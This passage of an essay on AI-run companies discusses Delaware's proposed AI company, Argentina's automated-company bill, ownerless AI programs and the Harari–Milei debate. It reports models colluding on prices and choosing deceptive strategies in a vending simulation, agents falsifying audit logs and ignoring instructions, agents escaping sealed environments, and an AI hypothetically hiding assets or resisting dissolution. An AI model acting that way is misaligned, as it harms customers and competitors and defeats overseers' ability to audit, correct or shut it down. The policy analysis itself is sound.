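The models also tried to fix prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* argues that competition, a private channel and weak oversight bring out more of this behaviour than a model shows when it works alone. It adds that the models chose deceptive strategies even though they knew they were in a simulation. Andon Labs' co-founder didn't think this was like people bluffing in a video game, because it is less clear that models distinguish a simulation from reality in a way that restrains them. If the businesses were real and in the United States, the price-fixing would be a crime, and the companies that owned the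 vending machines would be held responsible.

Critch's DAOs keep agreements much better than these models, which couldn't maintain a minimum price for snacks. Three of the DAOs divide the planet into sectors and avoid a war. Smart contracts might help the models keep agreements, for example by holding a deposit that a model would lose if it undercut the others.

### When nobody can find the owner

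Attribution works only if there is someone to attribute things to. Fagan asks what should happen when an AI system earns money and nobody can trace its owner. He imagines a program that collects news, sells newsletter subscriptions and pays for its own servers. If the record of its ownership disappeared, the program would keep operating.

Some owners might deliberately give up ownership of their AI systems. The economist Tyler Cowen has asked why anyone would own an AI system and pay tax on its earnings when they could renounce it and still use its services. A tax-filing program with no traceable owner could avoid paying tax and charge less than programs that paid it. AI systems can also create other AI systems that nobody asked for, and Cowen thinks those would have no owner.

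Fagan would rather use old property rules to give every such system an owner. If a program can be traced to its creator, the creator would own it and whatever it produces, as the owner of a cow owns its calf. If it can't be traced but sits on a company's private server, the company would own it. If an untraceable program runs on a public cloud service, it should belong to the first person who breaks its encryption and takes control, as a wild animal belongs to the hunter who catches it. If taking control of a program isn't worth the effort, a government or charity could offer a bounty.

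The hunting rule has serious problems. Breaking into a program on someone else's servers is usually a crime, so legislators would have to change the law, as Fagan acknowledges. Hunters might then break into programs whose owners just want privacy. The most capable hunter might be another AI-run company. A program that can copy itself may also survive the capture of one copy.

Untraceable ownership matters less for houses and mines, because American governments can bring a case against property linked to a crime even if they don't know who owns it. *United States v. Approximately 64,695 Pounds of Shark Fins* was a case against property, and a prosecutor could go after an ownerless program's warehouse in the same way. Untraceable ownership matters more for people with claims against the program. If an ownerless delivery robot knocked down a cyclist, she would have nobody to sue unless she could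 find the robot's money.

Arbel (2026) proposes to prevent the problem with an "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run, so that every action can be traced to a human owner. Supporters of a Delaware "artificial intelligence company" make a similar case in Fortune (2026). Arbel expects the AI systems in control of an A-corp to share that control only with systems that have the same goals. That would let courts influence the company through fines, because a company with consistent goals will try to avoid them. It would also create wealthy AI-run companies that pursue consistent goals for years, which is close to what Critch worries about.

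### How far this is from Critch's DAOs

Critch's first DAOs find companies that could do business together, email them and take a cut of the profits. Today's agents could try this under present law, since they can write the emails, sign contracts through an LLC and receive the money. The legal obstacles are small at this stage because a DAO with one cooperative human can do nearly everything a memberless company could.

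Skill is a much bigger obstacle. By day 90 Critch's DAOs can predict the stock market and the behaviour of human institutions very reliably, and no agent in these experiments comes close to that. But AI agents are improving quickly, and in about a year they went from losing money on an office fridge to managing a shop with two employees. They might also earn more from other work than from shopkeeping, since current models are much better at writing software than the early shop agents were at selling goods.

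To buy a large landlord, as one of Critch's DAOs does, AI agents would still need a lot of money. Claude Opus 5 made a simulated profit of about $10,700 from running a vending machine for a year, so a landlord worth $1 billion would cost a year's profit from about 94,000 such machines. A rich human backer could put up the money, but would then normally own the landlord and could dismiss the AI system.

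Other people can also stop these agents. Andon Labs can replace Luna, a bank can close Aineko's account, and an AI company can stop serving the model that makes an agent's decisions. An agent could avoid some of this by using a freely downloadable model and keeping its money in bitcoin, but it would still have to rent computers from a company that could cut it off. In the near term, an AI system is likely to direct far more wealth by managing an established company's money than by founding its own company.

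## Proposed companies run by AI in Delaware and Argentina

Anyone who wants an AI system to run a business today has to use a form of company designed for people. In 2026, officials in Delaware and Argentina proposed forms designed for AI, arguing that these would make AI-run businesses easier to sue and shut down. Critics expect the new forms mainly to protect the people who profit from those businesses.

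Delaware's choice matters well beyond the state. Nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered there, including more than two thirds of the Fortune 500 (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*).

### One owner and an AI manager

The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, dated 2 June 2026, would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, and a regulatory sandbox (a supervised trial in which officials can exempt participants from some ordinary rules).

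Each AIC would have a single owner, called its member, and an AI agent as its manager. The agent could sign a lease or buy a warehouse in the AIC's name. Under the draft, the AIC owns all the assets and the agent only acts for it, although WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* describes the agent itself as able to own assets.

A member can be an individual or a Delaware company, but only a Delaware company or similar body can apply to join the sandbox. Someone who wanted to test an AI-run wholesaler would therefore first set up an LLC, which would become the AIC's member. The AIC's public certificate would name the LLC, but Delaware doesn't publish who owns an LLC. Officials could ask the founder for this information, but the public couldn't use the state's freedom of information law to see her answer.

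The draft rules out Bayern's memberless company because an AIC dissolves once it has no member, and its private operating agreement can't change that. The member can read all the AIC's records and retrain the agent, and must swear that it can switch the agent off. If the AIC loses its agent, the member must appoint another within 30 days and run the business in the meantime.

### How much money the owner could lose

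The member must put in enough money to make the AIC "adequately capitalized". If the Secretary of State set the minimum capital at $100,000, an AIC with $1 million of debts would need more than $1.1 million of assets, including at least $100,000 in cash. It would also need enough capital for its particular business, which is a vaguer test.

The member normally isn't liable for the AIC's debts. The member can lose that protection if the AIC had too little capital when it caused harm, or if the member used the AIC for fraud or wilful lawbreaking. The member is also liable if it lets the AIC do business that the member should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose.

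Another clause could cost the member more, because it requires the member to keep adding money "as necessary" to maintain the AIC's capital, and creditors can enforce this duty. If an AIC with $2 million caused $50 million of damage, the member would, on a literal reading, have to cover the whole shortfall, which would leave very little of the liability shield. A court might read the clause more narrowly, because the draft also makes the AIC's debts its own. And if the member were an LLC with little money, ordinary company law would still protect the LLC's owners. The victims' compensation might therefore depend mostly on how much capital officials had required the LLC to have.

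Courts often need to decide what a company's managers knew or intended, which is hard when the manager is software. The draft therefore presumes that an AI agent knows any fact it holds or can derive from its training, and that it intends the foreseeable consequences of its acts. The law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) warns that nobody yet knows how these presumptions would work in practice.

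### Whom it could deal with, and what it must record

Under the June text, an AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking, although Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) describes the exclusion as covering financial services. An AIC could apparently run an investment fund, which is a more direct way to gain control of other companies than selling goods.

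During the trial, an AIC could test its product or service only with other organisations, not with individual consumers. Before dealing with one, it would have to disclose:

- the member's name, contact details and registration number;
- that the AIC and its member have a liability shield for the transaction;
- that Delaware doesn't endorse the product or service;
- when the test will end;
- where to complain, and that Delaware's Court of Chancery will hear any dispute.

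The agent must also document every action in a signed record. The member must keep the business records for at least two years after leaving the sandbox, and state officials can inspect them on request. State Representative Krista Griffith told Delaware Public Media that an attorney would review the logs, and Fasken describes software limits that the agent would check before it acted. The June text mentions neither the attorney review nor the software limits, so they may come from later work on the proposal.

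An agent might falsify its own log to hide something. Fasken points to recent reports of AI agents that manipulated audit logs and ignored instructions. Officials could compare the log with bank statements and suppliers' invoices, which would be harder for an agent to alter. This would catch a false record of a payment more easily than a false reason for the payment.

### Admission and shutdown

A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of Delaware's supreme court, would decide who could join. Six members would have to agree. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide, though this could be extended, and applicants couldn't appeal.

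Each test could last up to 24 months. The sandbox would close 30 months after it began, and the law would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it.

The Secretary of State could also end a test immediately and order the AIC dissolved. The Secretary would need only reasonable grounds to believe that the participant was breaking the rules, about to break them, or harming the interests of Delaware or its residents. The participant could appeal only to the committee, whereas Yukos had eight months to fight the Russian state in court.

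### Could one AIC own another?

The draft forbids an AIC from being the member of another AIC. But an AIC could own an ordinary LLC, if that fitted its stated purpose, and the LLC could then apply to become the member of a second AIC. The committee could refuse the application, but the draft doesn't clearly forbid this arrangement. An AIC could also buy ordinary companies without each purchase using up one of the committee's approvals.

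AICs could hardly multiply in seconds during the trial, since each test needs its own application. The draft does not limit how many AICs one owner may have, how much they may own in total or how quickly they may trade. The committee could impose such limits as conditions of entry, for example by capping an AIC's assets at $5 million.

The capital rules wouldn't keep AICs small. With a $100,000 minimum, an AIC that had slightly more than that could borrow $10 million, buy a block of flats and still pass the numerical tests. If the flats then lost 5% of their value, it would fail the tests, and the member would have to put in about $500,000. The rules limit losses much better than they limit growth, and a profitable AIC could expand for years while complying with them. If Delaware made AICs permanent and dropped the committee, limiting their size would require another rule.

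### The argument in Delaware

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, argue that AI-run commerce is already possible and that a ban would probably fail. They expect such commerce to move offshore, beyond the reach of any court, if the United States doesn't give it a way to operate under supervision. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, a company that builds legal rules into AI systems and leads the state's partnership with industry on AICs.

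David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem", according to WHYY. Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia saw no overall plan for dealing with the harm such companies might cause. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects the liability shield to be too generous, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, replied that the state would be irresponsible to ignore the subject when so many companies register there.

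Hoffman's objection is hard to answer, because an ordinary LLC already lets an AI system run a business and protects its owners. A founder who wanted to avoid supervision could keep using an LLC. The sandbox would therefore attract the businesses most willing to show officials their records, and officials might not learn much about other businesses from a good result. Delaware could still learn from the cooperative businesses, for example how often agents exceed their authority.

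In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, which made the timing of Delaware's proposal awkward. State Senator Stephanie Hansen said such incidents gave her pause. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee that worked on the sandbox, answered that those agents had escaped sealed computing environments, while Delaware was proposing a set of legal rules. He compared the sealed environments to a firewall and the legal rules to a fire code. The comparison is fair, but a fire code works because inspectors can look inside the building, and an agent that can leave its computing environment might also mislead an inspector.

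Revenue is part of the AIC's appeal to Delaware. According to Fasken, companies contribute more than $2 billion to the state's budget, about a third of its revenue, and Texas and Nevada are competing for their registrations. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so it would take about 20,000 of them to add 1% to that $2 billion. A small trial would earn almost nothing, but a permanent scheme could bring in a lot if agents became common. State Representative Frank Burns told Delaware Public Media that he saw the AIC as a way to sell a liability shield, and that it would encourage people to use riskier models.

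### Comer's letter and the 2027 session

On 26 October 2026, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, James Comer, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer. Comer feared that AICs could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless actions. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies* adds that he worried about regulatory capture, with hidden interests using state rules to shut out competitors. Comer asked for documents going back to January 2025, including "internal AI chat logs", by 9 November.

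He was suspicious partly because of who had written the proposal. A lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger, a Delaware firm, drafted the bill, and the state paid Norm Ai $10,000 for consulting in September. The law firm replied that practising lawyers have always helped write Delaware's company law. Meyer pointed out that the letter had arrived just before an election and said he would wait a few days before responding.

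*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats then won the House, so Comer will lose the chair in January. The new majority promised many investigations into AI companies and might take up the matter itself. Burns thinks the worst outcome for Delaware would be Congress taking over company law altogether.

In late November the bill was still a draft that nobody had introduced. Griffith said the state's AI Commission had questions and hadn't sent it to the governor or the legislature, which returns in January 2027. Because the bill includes a tax, it would need votes from three fifths of the members of each chamber to pass.

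### Argentina's "automated company"

Argentina's government proposed a permanent form of company instead of a trial. On 1 June 2026 it sent the Senate a bill to replace the country's 1972 company law. One article defines an "automated company" as one that pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents, without needing employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria* quotes an official who gave the example of a newspaper hiring a company whose algorithm writes news articles. That company would use its own assets to pay for any harm it caused.

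Argentina's bill would require these companies to include the word "Automatizada" in their names, according to Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores*. The bill draws on academic work by Emiliano Kargieman, who runs the satellite company Satellogic. El Destape's *Empresas sin empleados, dueños invisibles y justicia offshore*, which is hostile to the bill, criticizes the government for leaving out the emergency off switch that Kargieman had proposed. It also says that companies could keep their algorithms secret as industrial property and choose foreign law for disputes between partners. Delaware's draft, by contrast, would require the member to swear that it could turn the agent off, and would let officials inspect the agent's records.

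The definition of these businesses removes the need for employees in ordinary operation but doesn't mention shareholders. It is narrower than President Javier Milei's term for them, "non-human corporations", which suggests that they would need no human shareholders or managers. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* explains that the company, not the software, would be the legal person. An AI agent therefore couldn't own the shares, though another company could.

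Readers of the bill disagree about whether it requires a human administrator. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found that the original text allowed AI agents to replace people on the board, while at least one commentator thinks the bill still requires a human administrator. According to Ámbito's *Sociedades dirigidas por la Inteligencia Artificial*, AI consultant Alan Daitch called the dispute a false debate because people would still be responsible in the end.

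The bill also creates a legal form for DAOs, with clearer rules on liability. According to the legal analysis *Algocracia y DAO*, the DAO's assets cover harm caused by its software, while an administrator is liable for their own deceit, abuse of power or breach of the law. Someone who lost money through a coding error could sue the DAO, but would need evidence of misconduct to sue the administrator.

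In August, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that the party's senators would try to amend the bill to require responsible humans for every automated company. Senators were still discussing the text in October. A separate bill in Argentina's lower house, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies and provides for identifying real owners. It would let companies register within 24 hours, much faster than Delaware's committee could admit an AIC.

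### Harari and Milei on punishing a company

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected four days after Milei described his plan in the *Financial Times*. La Nación's *La respuesta de Milei a Yuval Harari por cuestionar su iniciativa* quotes him as writing that companies run by AI could own assets, hire people, sue and perhaps donate to political campaigns without any human taking part. He called legal personhood a master key to the financial, economic and political systems. A country that granted it might become an "AI state", where non-human corporations ruled the inhabitants, according to Búsqueda's *Milei defiende su apuesta por una IA sin regulación*. He also thought AI systems would be hard to deter because they can't go to prison.

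Milei replied in a letter on 18 June that AI-run companies would face the same penalties as any others (Kidd, *Milei entra en una disputa con Harari por su defensa*). He said that if an AI deceived him, he would rather have a company whose assets he could claim than no protection at all. He also argued that an AI company might be more careful than a human executive, because bankruptcy or dissolution would be a kind of death for it (summarised in La Nueva's *Milei defendió a las empresas manejadas por IA*).

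Milei is right about the assets. The cyclist knocked down by an ownerless robot would be better off if the robot belonged to a company with a bank account. But a company can lose only what it has. Suppose an AI-run company with $2 million could earn another $500,000 from a plan that had a 10% chance of causing $50 million of damage. The company would lose at most $2.5 million if the damage happened, or about $250,000 on average. The plan would look profitable even though it would cause an average of $5 million of damage. A company run by people has the same incentive, but its managers might also worry about prison or their reputations. Delaware's draft partly addresses this problem by making the owner replace lost capital.

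Milei's comparison with death depends on the AI system's goals. Dissolving a company doesn't delete the model that ran it, and the same model might be running a thousand other companies. A system whose goal was to preserve one company might avoid breaking the law, but it might also hide the company's assets or fight a court order to dissolve it. Milei could answer that human owners do the same, as Yukos's managers did.

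Milei expects AI to produce more small companies rather than a few dominant ones, so he suggested that legal personhood could prevent concentration. Having many companies wouldn't remove the danger in Critch's story, in which dozens of DAOs compete and people still lose control. Harari's point about politics also counts against Milei's argument, because fines and dissolution need officials willing to impose them, and a rich company could spend years helping to choose those officials before it broke any law.

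### What an A-corp would add

Arbel's *How to Count AIs*, published in March 2026, proposes the A-corp, a company that people would own and AI systems would run. An AI system can copy itself, split up or disappear, so a victim may not know which system harmed her. With an A-corp, she could sue the company.

Human ownership is also the proposal's main protection against disempowerment. If an A-corp earned $1 billion, that wealth would ultimately belong to people, even if they did little to earn it. A world full of profitable A-corps could therefore leave people richer. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a related argument for letting AI systems hold property and make contracts. They think AI systems would then gain more from trading with people than from fighting them, and would have something to lose if they broke the rules.

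This is a reasonable answer to the fear that AI systems will own everything, but a weaker answer to the fear that they will make all the decisions. Much like Critch's shareholders, the owners of an A-corp would have a financial claim on a company whose decisions they no longer understood. To keep real power, they would need to be able to remove the AI systems and still have a working business. The argument about trade also depends on people having something to offer. An AI-run mine might gain a lot from selling to people today, but very little once most of its customers were other AI-run companies.

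### States that deny personhood to AI

Other American states have legislated against AI personhood. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies legal personhood to AI systems, animals and the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024.

These laws would probably do little to stop AI-run entities from acquiring property, because a company can still own the assets while an AI agent makes the decisions. The bans would matter more if someone asked a court to let an AI system hold shares or a bank account in its own name.

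Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would go much further by preventing AI systems from owning property and from serving as directors or managers of companies. The bill lapses when the legislative session ends in December 2026 unless both chambers pass it first. Such a law might apply to Manfred's company, Aineko LLC, if the agent actually manages it. It would be harder to apply to a Delaware AIC, because Delaware law would govern the AIC's management. A company might also satisfy the ban by having a human manager approve everything the software suggested, in which case the software would still make the decisions.

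### Faster transfers or easier reversal?

Legal recognition would probably make transfers only slightly faster. Delaware already registers ordinary LLCs within an hour for an extra fee, and an AI system can run one with one person's help. An AIC would have to wait for the committee. It might save time later, because a seller's lawyer could cite a statute on whether an AI agent can bind the buyer. Argentina's bill might speed up transfers more, since founders could use the new form permanently and outside any trial.

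Delaware's draft would make it considerably easier to remove an AI system from control. Suppose an AIC buys a block of flats for $10 million, and the Secretary of State orders it dissolved a month later. The member can switch off the agent that day, so an AI agent no longer decides what happens to the flats. Settling the debts takes longer, because creditors must have at least 120 days to respond to a notice, and some can sue for up to three years. The sale isn't reversed, and the member gets whatever is left after the debts are settled.

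This works less well if the member is an LLC directed by another AI system. The draft forbids one AIC from directly owning another, but it doesn't require a person to make the member's decisions. Officials could fix that by asking every applicant to name a human who controls the member and can overrule the agent.

A larger gap is that registering as an AIC is voluntary. An AI-run entity that expected to need protection from reversal would stay an LLC, and the Secretary of State's new power wouldn't apply to it. To close the gap, Delaware would have to require every AI-run business to register as an AIC and find a way to tell when a human manager was only signing off on the software's decisions.

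The power to suspend might also become harder to use over time. With five small AICs in a trial, the Secretary of State could shut one down with little disruption. If Delaware later had 100,000 of them, they would bring in $100 million a year, and other businesses would rely on them for deliveries, accounts and repairs. The Secretary of State would also be deciding whether to dissolve a company that the same department had registered, while the department wanted to attract more.
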